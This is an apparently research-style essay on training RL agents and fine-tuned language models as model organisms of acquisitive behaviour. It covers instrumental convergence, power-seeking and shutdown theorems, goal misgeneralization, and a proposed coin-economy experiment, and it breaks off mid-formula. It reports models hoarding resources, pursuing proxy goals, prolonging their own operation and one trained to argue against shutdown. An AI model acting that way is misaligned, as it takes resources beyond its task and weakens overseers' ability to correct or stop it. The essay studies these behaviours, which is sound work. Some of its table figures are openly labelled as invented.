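# From-Scratch Reinforcement-Learning Agents and Fine-Tuned Language Models as Test Subjects for Acquisitive Behaviour

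## What are the two kinds of agent, and what would make either one acquisitive?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule scores what it did, and training changes the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers use this method to train programs that play games and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots and software agents. Some researchers worry that it could also produce systems that gather much more money, computing power or access than their work requires. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) expected that advanced systems that had learned the wrong goals would acquire resources, copy themselves and avoid shutdown.

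Testing that forecast requires training one of two kinds of agent and watching what it gathers. A from-scratch agent starts with random numbers in its network and learns only from its training environment. A fine-tuned language model has already learned from a huge body of text before it receives any reward.

### Model organisms

A model organism, in this field, is an AI system that researchers deliberately train to show an unwanted trait so that they can study it. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) at the AI developer Anthropic argued for building such systems. They objected that people were choosing research directions based on philosophical arguments, without even a toy example of the serious failures to examine. With a model organism, researchers can vary the training to see when the trait appears, and they can test a safety technique on a system that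 certainly has the problem.

Hubinger and colleagues laid out four grades of realism for model organisms, based on how much researchers help to produce the undesirable behaviour. At the lowest grade, a model can do the undesirable thing when researchers train or prompt it to. At the second, the behaviour appears in a training setup chosen to make it likely. At the third, it appears in ordinary training, and at the highest, it appears even though the developers designed the training to prevent it. The lowest grade shows only that the behaviour is possible, while the highest gives some evidence of how likely it is in practice.

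The grades matter a good deal for acquisitiveness. If a researcher rewards an agent for every coin it hoards and it then hoards coins, the result belongs in the lowest grade. It would be much more interesting if an agent hoarded even though its reward depended only on filling orders.

### How reinforcement learning works

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number. The policy is the rule, held in the network's weights, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, meaning the sum of all rewards with later ones counted for less. In the textbook version, here from *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), the return of a single run is

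$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. The best policy is the one whose runs have the highest G on average. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 at step 60 counts for about 0.55 at the start. With γ at 0.9 it counts for about 0.002, and an agent trained that way has next to no reason to invest in anything that pays off at step 60.

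A rollout is one recorded run of the agent through a task or game. Training collects a batch of rollouts, compares their returns and shifts the weights so that the actions in the better runs become more probable. Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, did this with a language model playing Freeciv, an open-source game of empire building. Each round of training used 64 rollouts, eight games from each of eight saved positions. In their simplest setup, the reward was the final score, and the update depended on how each game's score compared with the scores of the other seven from the same position. Training ran in four phases of twelve rounds each, starting with the last 20 turns of the game and working back to the full 120.

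This procedure does not identify why a run went well, so if runs with large stockpiles tend to score well, stockpiling becomes more probable, even where the stockpile contributed nothing to the score.

A training seed is the random starting number of a training run. Repeating the run with new seeds shows how much of a result is luck, which can be a lot. In the last phase, which used the final score as reward, Liu and colleagues' three runs, each with a different seed, gained 4.3, 4.6 and −0.3 points. A researcher who ran only one seed could have concluded either that the phase worked or that it did nothing.

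### The two pipelines

A from-scratch agent begins with random weights, so its first actions are close to random. It then alternates between playing and having its weights updated, usually a very large number of times. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained such agents in Craftax-Classic, a fast version of a small survival game. The agent receives 1,345 numbers that describe its surroundings and chooses among 17 actions, including collecting materials, crafting tools, fighting and eating. They ran the billion-step training with five seeds. The agent reads no text, so it can only have picked up ideas about wealth from the game.

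A language model passes through more stages:

1. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example responses that people or other models have written.
3. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses or actions and a reward adjusts them. The reward may come from a model of human preferences, as in the training that Ngo and colleagues took as their template for advanced AI, or from a program such as a game's scoring code.

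By the third stage the policy is far from random. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to play Freeciv, and it averaged 7.4 points over a full game before any reinforcement learning and 23.2 after training on the final score. Even at the start, the game interface rejected only 6% of the model's decisions. The model's prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to behaviours before reinforcement learning begins, already favoured some behaviours useful for running an empire, and it may also favour saving or hoarding.

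Many published language-model organisms never reach the third stage. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) taught a small model to argue against its own shutdown by fine-tuning it on written answers, then tested it in 36 interactive scenarios with three training seeds. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes models built to please a chosen authority. The researchers instructed a model to serve that authority, kept the rollouts in which it did, had it rewrite its reasoning to remove the instruction, and fine-tuned on the result.

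These organisms are useful for testing detection methods, but they cannot show that a reward would have produced the trait, because it was in the training examples from the start. The relevant system for studying the effect of reward is a language model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. From here on, "fine-tuned language model" refers to this kind of system unless the text says otherwise.

### Instrumental convergence, and an objection

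The main theoretical reason to expect agents to gather surplus resources is the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. According to the thesis, some intermediate aims raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Acquiring resources is the standard example, since resources such as money are useful for most goals.

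Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this treats several claims as one. Goal Realization holds that certain things would help agents reach their goals. Goal Pursuit holds that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his own aims, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He finds that neither the leading informal argument nor a leading theorem about power-seeking establishes Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is the claim that arguments for existential risk depend on.

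In a small simulated economy nobody could test that version anyway.

Researchers can use an organism to test Goal Pursuit on a modest scale, by checking whether a trained agent goes after resources that would help with many goals when its present goal does not need them. Thorstad accepts that a simple agent trained on a game of keys and chests may come to collect keys for their own sake. He thinks a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to do so, and he reports that GPT-4o, when asked about the case, answered that hoarding keys would be counterproductive.

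That is fairly weak evidence, because a model's answer to a question about strategy may not match what its policy does after thousands of rollouts in which hoarding coincided with reward. Still, he has a point about the choice of test subject. If he is right, a from-scratch agent could hoard in an experiment where a language model would not, and we would learn little about deployed systems from the result.

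### Three kinds of gathering

An agent is acquisitive if it tends to gather more resources or options than its present task needs, including in situations where training never rewarded the gathering. This excludes gathering that the task requires or that insures against uncertainty. The case of interest is an agent that keeps gathering when the stock serves no task at all. A recording of a single run may not be enough to distinguish these cases.

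A small example shows how the two kinds of agent differ. An agent starts with 10 coins and earns 1 coin per step. A machine costs 10 coins and adds 1 coin to every later step. An order that needs 90 coins is due at step 60, and the agent receives a reward only for filling it.

Without a machine, the agent ends with 10 + 60 = 70 coins and fails to fill the order. If it buys a machine at the start, it has no coins left but earns 2 per step, so it ends with 120 and fills the order. By step 5 it has 10 coins again. If it spends them on a second machine, it earns 3 coins per step for the remaining 55 steps and ends with 165, but it gets no more reward because it fills the same order.

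| Purchases | Coins at step 60 if machines never break | Coins at step 60 if the first machine breaks at step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 (fails) | 70 (fails) |
| One at the start | 120 (succeeds) | 70 (fails) |
| One at the start, one at step 5 | 165 (succeeds) | 115 (succeeds) |

Buying the first machine is part of the task. An agent that buys it at step t ends with 120 − t coins, so buying it at any step up to 30 is early enough. An experimenter who counts that purchase as acquisitive is measuring competence.

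Buying the second machine is evidence about acquisitiveness only if the agent faces no uncertainty. If machines can break, the second one serves as insurance, as the last column shows. If early breakdowns happen in even one game in twenty, the second machine raises the expected reward, so training will favour buying it. Uncertainty about the size of the order has the same effect, since 165 coins will cover an order for 150 but 120 coins will not.

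So the machines must never break, the agent must be able to observe the size and date of the order, and it must have trained long enough under those conditions to have learned them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) illustrates the last requirement with agents trained in a grid world where monsters attack and shields give protection. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so gathering shields made sense. An agent trained only on 25-step episodes had hardly ever seen the world without monsters, and it kept collecting shields after they were gone. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on longer episodes collected shields at roughly the rate of an agent that acts at random.

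The clearest case of an agent continuing to gather something after it stops being useful comes from the keys-and-chests game that Thorstad mentions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent for each chest it opened, and each chest took one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels reversed that ratio. In testing, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

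The training levels could not have exposed this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) illustrates the problem with a version of the same game. When a level has 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for themselves behaves much like one that values only chests, but with 10 keys and 3 chests the two usually behave differently. Similarly, in the coin economy, buying a second machine when the order is for 160 coins would not show that an agent values machines for themselves, because any competent agent would buy it.

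An indifferent agent will also sometimes make the second purchase, because the reward does not punish it. A purchase rate therefore needs a baseline, such as the random agent in the monster experiment.

### Has anyone trained one?

A brief search of preprints in October 2026, most of them from 2025 and 2026, found no agent of either kind trained to be acquisitive in an open-ended economy, though it may have missed one.

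The nearest from-scratch case found is the work of Ji and colleagues, who train agents on empowerment, a measure of how many different futures an agent can bring about from its current state. Formally, the empowerment of a state s₀ is the largest achievable value of I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s₀), the information that a choice of skill Z carries about the later state S₊. One policy learns skills, which provide an estimate of empowerment. A second policy receives this estimate as its reward and learns to reach states where the estimate is high.

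The resulting agents gathered wood and saplings, built crafting tables and made tools. They unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run without being rewarded for any of them. Agents rewarded only for survival did not do the more complex crafting.

The researchers defined empowerment over the agent's inventory, so the agent is rewarded for what its inventory makes possible. This was a sensible choice, since an agent empowered over its own health might learn skills that damage its health. The gathering looks like acquisitiveness, but there is no separate task whose needs it could exceed. The researchers do not present the agents as an example of misalignment.

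The closest match among language models is the Freeciv agent of Liu and colleagues, which was trained by reinforcement learning in a long game with many things to accumulate. But Freeciv computes its score from quantities such as citizens, technologies, wonders and culture, and the main experiments measure how far that score rises. An agent that founds another city may therefore be doing what it is rewarded for.

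Other work provides simulated economies but does not train agents in them. *EcoGym* (2026) evaluates language models in simulated businesses with a handful of actions and no fixed end. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes training them in economic simulators. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), each agent starts with 38 units of energy and uses 3 a day to keep running, so it lasts less than 13 days without income, and a reserve is insurance against running out. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports that language models given a profit mandate in the prompt acknowledged risks and then rationalised permissive conclusions, but no training produced this behaviour.

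An experiment on acquisitiveness needs a task that the agent can finish, such as the order for 90 coins, in an economy that lets it keep buying afterwards. Adding reinforcement learning to an existing economy would not be enough by itself. If the objective is a running total, as in the *EcoGym* scenario that counts daily users, every extra unit counts towards the objective, so none is surplus.

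## What can be traced to the reward when an agent starts from random weights?

Suppose a researcher has built such an economy, and the trained agent keeps buying machines after it has enough income to fill its order. The reward is the obvious possible cause. With a from-scratch agent, the researcher can check this fairly directly by training more agents the same way but with a different reward, then comparing what they do. None of these agents has read anything about saving or business, so a difference that holds up across many runs must come from the reward.

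### Comparing rewards

A reward arm is a set of training runs that use the same reward. All arms share the network design, the algorithm, the environment and the length of training, and within an arm only the training seed changes. Two agents with the same reward can still differ by chance, so the effect of reward a compared with reward b is a difference between averages:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{a,b} = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i=1}^{n_a} B_i^{a} - \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{j=1}^{n_b} B_j^{b}$$

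B is the behaviour under study, measured for each trained agent in the same test games, and n is the number of training runs in an arm. If s is the standard deviation of B across an arm's runs, the standard error of the difference in mean B between arms a and b is √(s_a²/n_a + s_b²/n_b).

The sample size for a claim about the reward is the number of training runs. Ten thousand test games with one agent measure that agent's behaviour very precisely, but they count as only one observation of the reward's effect.

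In the coin economy, with machines that never break, step 5 is a good test position. The agent has one machine running and 10 coins in hand, and it is already on course to fill the order for 90 coins without a second machine. The measure is the probability that it buys a second machine at that step. Counting purchases over the whole game would not work, because even an aimless agent would eventually buy another machine.

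Three arms are enough for a first experiment. The figures in the last column are invented.

| Arm | Payment at step 60 | Average probability of buying in the test position |
|---|---|---|
| Order filled | 1 if the agent has 90 coins, otherwise 0 | 0.80 |
| Coins held | Proportional to the number of coins | 0.97 |
| Sham reward | A random draw from the payments in the order arm at the same stage of training | 0.50 |

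With ten runs per arm and a spread of 0.15 in each, the standard error of a difference is about 0.07. The order arm exceeds the sham arm by 0.30, more than four standard errors. That would be a striking result, because the order reward gives no credit for the second machine yet led agents to buy it. If the order arm had come out at 0.55 instead, the difference would be smaller than its standard error and there would be no evidence of an effect.

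The coins arm checks that the training and the measurement work. A machine costs 10 coins, and one bought at step t produces 60 − t coins by the end, so an agent rewarded for coins should keep buying until step 49. If agents in this arm did not buy machines, the training or the measurement would be faulty, and a low figure in the order arm would mean little.

The sham arm provides the baseline. Its agents go through the same updates with the same amount of reward, but nothing they do affects that reward. Any tendency to buy that comes from the network's starting weights or from quirks of the algorithm should therefore show up in these agents too.

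### Other influences on the outcome

The comparison gives the effect of the reward in one particular setup, and the same reward may do something else in another.

Exploration can affect whether the agent learns to buy a second machine. During training the agent still takes some actions at random, and it may waste coins on machines near the end, when they no longer earn back their price. Nine such purchases, one at each step from 51 to 59, lose 45 coins altogether. An agent that had one machine before these purchases ends with 75 coins and misses the order, while an agent that had two ends with 120 and fills it. The second machine makes up for the wasted coins, so the order reward favours buying it while the agent is still making these mistakes. The agent may keep buying it even after the mistakes stop. A researcher could test this by continuing training for a long time with little randomness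 and seeing whether the agent buys the second machine less often.

An agent's behaviour also depends on when training stops. *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah and colleagues, describes an agent rewarded for chopping trees in a world where trees grew back faster when more were standing. As the agent became competent, it cut down every tree in most copies of the world, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Later it learned to hold back, and usually six to nine of the ten trees remained. Testing the agent when its chopping first peaked would therefore have missed the restraint it learned later. When the researchers changed the world so that trees could not regrow once all were gone, the agent drove them extinct and had no chance to learn restraint.

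Image size can affect which object an agent appears to prefer. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the program shrank each image before passing it to the network, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent's choice may therefore reflect what it could see rather than a preference for colour over shape. Similarly, if an agent in a simulated economy gathers one good and ignores another, the reason could be that the ignored good is harder to see.

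### CoinRun

Even a clean comparison does not show which goal the agent has learned. The standard demonstration is an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for touching the coin and no other reward. Throughout training, the coin was at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels.

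The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but touching the coin and reaching the end had always gone together, so the agent had never been given a reason to prefer one goal over the other.

In further runs, the researchers placed the coin at a random position in some training levels. Doing this in 2% of the levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin, and larger shares helped more. The coin's reward was 10 in every run, so this change in the learned goal came from the levels alone.

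The number of random placements an agent needs seems to depend on the game. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese in the top right corner, the researchers placed the cheese at random within larger and larger regions around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so without a baseline its success rate might look like a moderate interest in coins. Langosco and colleagues used the rate at which an agent would touch an invisible coin as their baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports a similar comparison in which the trained agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels and the baseline agent in 55.50%. It suggests that this small gap may exist only because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

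The goal of "reaching the end" was also ambiguous. The training algorithm has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward, and the actor learns from the critic's predictions. The critic predicted the most reward when the agent was touching the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. So the researchers built levels with a wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. The same reward had trained the actor to go right and the critic to value the wall.

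Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up substitute goals that are easier to learn than the real one, either because they depend on simpler features or because they come up more often. Coins would be an obvious substitute in the coin economy, because they arrive at every step, while the order is rewarded only once, at the end. An agent that tries to finish with as many coins as possible will always fill an order for 90, so the order reward never corrects that goal.

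A researcher could separate the two goals by making the agent choose between keeping the 90 coins and handing them over to complete the order.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* contains a theorem about when such substitutes can survive training. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the substitute goal can cost the agent reward, and let ε be how far the trained agent may fall short of the best possible average return, on a scale from 0 to 1. If α is no larger than ε, some policy that pursues the substitute everywhere counts as successfully trained. For example, if the agent may fall short by 0.01, the substitute can survive when pursuing it can cost reward in at most 1% of the levels. The theorem shows only that the substitute can survive, and how often it does depends on the network and the algorithm.

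The paper's proposed remedy is to let an adversary pick the levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. In gridworld experiments, training methods of this kind resisted substitute goals better than ordinary training on random levels, though they sometimes failed too. This would not help with the coin economy as it stands, because an agent that hoards coins still fills every order, which leaves no shortfall for the adversary to find. For the remedy to work there, surplus machines would first have to reduce the agent's reward.

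### An economy that pays for coins

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known economy with from-scratch agents, built to study taxation. Four agents move around a map, gather wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses. A house earns its builder between 11.3 and 22.2 coins, depending on the agent's skill. A game lasts 1,000 steps.

The agents' reward comes from a utility function that rises with coins and falls with labour:

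$$u = \frac{x^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - l$$

where x is the number of coins the agent holds, l is the labour it has performed so far, and η controls how quickly extra coins lose their value. At each step the reward is the change in u. An additional coin is worth about x^(−η), so if η is 0.5, a coin adds 0.5 to the utility of an agent that holds 4 coins and 0.1 to that of an agent that holds 100. If earning a coin takes labour worth 0.2, the agent should stop when it has 25.

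The agents learned a division of labour that nobody had programmed. The two with the lowest building skill gathered wood and stone and sold them, and the most skilled one spent nearly all its effort on building. The remaining agent built several houses early on, then switched to gathering and selling.

The agents also learned to lower their average tax rate by alternating between high and low incomes over the ten tax periods in each game.

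The researchers compared four tax regimes, using ten seeds. Since taxes change how much an agent keeps, this is close to comparing agents trained on different rewards. When a learned policy set the taxes, incomes were 47% more equal than in an untaxed economy and total production was 11% lower. *The AI Economist* (2021), a later version of the work, explains that agents work less at higher tax rates because they gain less from working. These results are good examples of behaviour that follows from the reward. However, the agents did not start the tax phase from random weights. Zheng and colleagues first trained them without taxes to keep the learning stable, so the differences between regimes reflect how agents already trained in an untaxed economy adapted to each one.

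The four agents are one observation of what training produces, because they all used the same network weights. A useful trick that one agent learned was immediately available to the others. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used separately trained agents and points out that each such agent has to discover trading through its own exploration. That makes discovery harder.

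An agent's wealth in this economy does not show whether accumulation arises unrewarded, because coins are part of the reward, much as cities add to the score in Freeciv. Nor does an agent's decision to stop, since the reward formula determines when another coin is no longer worth the effort. Wood and stone would be a better test because they add nothing to utility until the agent turns them into coins. Regularly finishing with large unsold stocks and continuing to gather when there was no time left to sell would be closer to acquisitive behaviour, provided that the surplus exceeded what a sham arm produced.

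### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the idea of instrumental convergence a mathematical form. They consider an environment with a fixed set of states and ask which actions are best under many different reward functions. They define the power of a state s as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^{*}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

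where R is a reward function drawn at random, V* is the highest expected return that an agent can achieve from s under R, and γ is the discount factor. The power of a state is thus an average, over many possible goals, of how well an agent starting there could do.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, and the power of that state is 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there can choose the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3 on average.

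The main proof uses symmetry. Suppose going left leads to one place where the agent can settle and going right leads to two. If a reward function makes left the best choice, swapping the reward of the left-hand place with that of one on the right makes right the best choice. So at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left, and in many environments most reward functions favour keeping options open over being shut down.

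The theorem concerns optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave learned policies to future work. It also holds for most reward functions, whereas an agent is trained on one in particular. With the order reward, buying the second machine and not buying it are both optimal, so the theorem does not predict which of them training will produce. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds that theorems of this type make rather specific assumptions about agents' goals and the decisions they face. He thinks the general claim has some truth, but argues that in many situations we cannot rank an agent's options by power unless we already know something about its goals, which limits how much the claim predicts.

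Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the trained agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, this set includes goals that favour the coin and goals that favour the end of the level. They assume that the agent learns one goal drawn uniformly at random from the set.

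The agent now reaches an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. If it carries on, it can reach n states that it can keep returning to. If a goal makes shutting down best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the n states gives a goal that makes carrying on best, because the agent receives the shutdown reward once but can collect the other repeatedly. The swapped goal fits the training data just as well, since training never visited any of these states. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has n counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n+1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 90% when there are nine such states.

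The proof requires a discount factor close to 1 and a new situation that is cut off from every state the agent saw in training. It would not apply directly to the test position in the coin economy, because agents pass through that position constantly during training. Krakovna and Kramar list these conditions, along with the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues against the equal-chances assumption. In his example, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an unattended albino snake, even if it has never seen one, because what it learned about theft carries over. Under the equal-chances assumption, its training would be no guide to what it does, and adding more kinds of misbehaviour to its options would make good behaviour less likely. He concludes that the theorem provides no significant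 new evidence that advanced systems would be hard to shut down.

I think Thorstad is right about the assumption, though his evidence comes mostly from language models. CoinRun also counts against it. If the agent had been equally likely to learn to seek the coin or the end of the level, some training runs should have produced coin-seekers, but Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour with several seeds. A defender could reply that "equally likely" depends on how one counts reward functions, since there are infinitely many. Rejecting the assumption does not make trained agents safe, since the network in CoinRun was biased towards the wrong goal.

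### Counting the goals that agents learn

From-scratch agents are well suited to settling this dispute. How likely an agent is to learn each goal depends on what would happen over many training runs, and researchers can train small agents hundreds of times. They also know every state that training can reach, while nobody knows everything in a language model's pretraining text. Finally, each run starts from new random weights, whereas fine-tuning runs usually start from the same pretrained network and inherit its tendencies.

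In an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, which Thorstad describes, reinforcement-learning agents collected coins in small gridworlds where pressing a button made the game longer. Agents with an ordinary reward often learned to press it, since a longer game let them collect more coins. Agents whose reward was designed to make them indifferent to the game's length learned to choose between short and long games more or less at random. This is good evidence that the reward determined whether agents prolonged their own operation. But the extra time earned extra reward, so the experiment does not test what happens when several goals fit the training equally well.

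The closest test found is the maze study by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who trained over 1,000 agents. They simplified the maze to a 5 × 5 grid, redrew the objects so that lines and gems were equally visible, and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. Each agent then played 1,000 test levels with a yellow gem and a line of another colour. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

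When the other object was a red line, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem, though several had no preference. With a green line, the agents were divided, and many preferred the line. All had received the same reward and could still navigate.

The researchers trace much of this to how computers store colour. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to spot a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on green will head for a green line, while one that relies on red will prefer the gem. The textured backgrounds apparently made the red channel more useful, because the difference between red and green lines largely disappeared on a black background. Agents trained on a black background split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one, and many had no strong preference. How much an agent favoured green over red explained 56% of the variation in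 how it chose between the gem and the red line, so other factors also affected that choice.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results are hard to reconcile with Krakovna and Kramar's assumption of equal chances. Some goals were far more common than others, and changing the background changed how common they were. However, Ramanauskas and Şimşek were not testing that assumption, and a preference for gems has nothing to do with power.

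Some outcomes were very rare. In a further set of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If one training run in 500 produced a hoarder, an experiment with ten seeds would have only about a 2% chance of including one.

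## How does pretraining change what a reward does to a language model?

A language model that enters the coin economy may buy the second machine in its first game, before it has received any reward. Its pretraining text included business advice, strategy guides and stories about misers, any of which could have given it a habit of building up stock. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on the games it plays. A behaviour that never occurs in those games earns no reward, so training can't strengthen it. The effect of a reward therefore depends on the model's prior, and a short formula shows how much.

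### Staying close to the starting model

Many training recipes charge the policy a penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly to keep its language fluent and partly to stop it exploiting flaws in the reward. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe this arrangement. In the usual notation, training maximises

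$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where y is a whole response or game, r(y) is its reward, π₀ is the starting model and π is the model in training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the games that π plays. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. β sets the price of diverging.

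The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}$$

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each game's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β).

When a model chooses between hoarding and one other behaviour, let p be the probability of hoarding and Δ the extra reward that hoarding earns. Increasing p slightly raises the expected reward by Δ per unit of probability. It also raises the KL penalty, per unit of probability, by β times the amount by which log(p/(1−p)) exceeds its starting value. These two rates are equal at the optimum, so the odds of hoarding there are exp(Δ/β) times their starting value.

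With Δ = 1 and β = 0.5, that factor is about 7.4. The table applies it to three starting habits and also includes one case with a weaker penalty and one in which hoarding earns no extra reward.

| Hoarding before training | After, Δ = 0 | After, Δ = 1, β = 0.5 | After, Δ = 1, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 96% |
| 5% | 5% | 28% | 99.9% |
| 40% | 40% | 83% | over 99.9% |

In the third column, the same reward produces one model that almost never hoards and another that hoards in five games out of six. Anyone who tested only the trained models would probably blame the reward for the second result.

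The Δ = 0 column applies to the coin economy, because the order reward is the same with one machine or two. If a model already tended to buy the second machine after pretraining, it would keep doing so.

Even so, the number of games with a second machine can rise. Suppose the starting model buys no machine in 20% of games, one in 40% and two in 40%. Games without a machine miss the order and earn 0, and the others earn 1. With β at 0.5, the shares after training are about 3%, 48% and 48%. Surplus buying rises from 40% to 48% of games, although a second machine earns nothing extra. It rises because training favours games with at least one machine, including those with two.

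The test position described earlier avoids this mistake because the agent already has its first machine. In this example, the starting model and the trained model each buy a second one there half the time.

### Behaviour too rare to reinforce

Many recipes drop the penalty, including the one Liu and colleagues used for Freeciv. Without it, the formula doesn't limit how far a habit can grow, but the habit still has to occur in the training games to grow at all.

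Each phase of the Freeciv training came to 768 games. If a behaviour has probability 0.001 per game, the chance that it never appears in a phase is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{768} \approx 0.46$$

So in nearly half of such phases the reward could not affect the behaviour. A behaviour with probability 0.01 would almost certainly appear, about eight times on average. Over all four phases, which total 3,072 games, the chance of never seeing the rarer behaviour falls to about 5%. That chance is higher for a slow investment strategy, because the first phase covers only the last 20 turns of the game.

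A rare behaviour that appears and is rewarded once may still not become much more common. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an idealised version of the training step in which each update multiplies an action's old probability by an exponential of its estimated advantage, then rescales. This resembles the formula above, but without a penalty to keep the model near its starting point. Suppose each update raises the log odds of hoarding by 0.1. A habit at 40% then needs about 4 updates to reach 50%, a habit at 5% needs about 29, and a habit at 0.1% needs about 69. A short training run would therefore leave the rarest habit close to its original probability.

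Clay and colleagues used a deliberately trivial task to test how much the starting probability matters. They rewarded models for producing one particular film quotation and gave no reward for near misses. The table shows how often each model produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
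| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |

These models differ in more than their starting probabilities, so the researchers also varied the starting probability within each model. After some supervised training on the quotation, Qwen3-8B produced it 42.8% of the time, and reinforcement learning then raised that to 100%. When the researchers instead trained the models to avoid the quotation before reinforcement learning, none of the four learned to produce it.

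Dense rewards are an exception because they give partial credit for getting closer, so the model can learn a new behaviour in pieces. Clay and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one based on how many letters separated the answer from the quotation, and Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. On a competition maths problem, a model that started at about 4% reached 10% with an all-or-nothing reward and 92% with partial credit for intermediate steps. Training still strengthened only steps the model had sampled, but the complete solution could be new.

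Dense rewards can easily teach a model to accumulate. If a researcher rewarded the model for each coin as it arrived, every extra machine would soon bring in more reward, and the model could gradually learn a strategy it had never tried as a whole. The order reward doesn't allow this gradual learning, so if surplus buying appears under it, at least some of that tendency probably came from the model's prior.

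A model may also learn several competing habits during pretraining. *Echo Chamber* (2025) reports that when small models were pretrained on mixtures of mathematical text chosen by the researchers, reinforcement learning amplified one style of answer from the mixture and suppressed the others. A model that had learned both thrifty and expansive ways to run a business might likewise settle on one of them.

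### Comparing games within a group

Liu and colleagues' simplest reward scored each game against others from the same starting position. This is the central idea of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method for language models. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of faulty reward checks, give its formula. For a group of games with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of game i is

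$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

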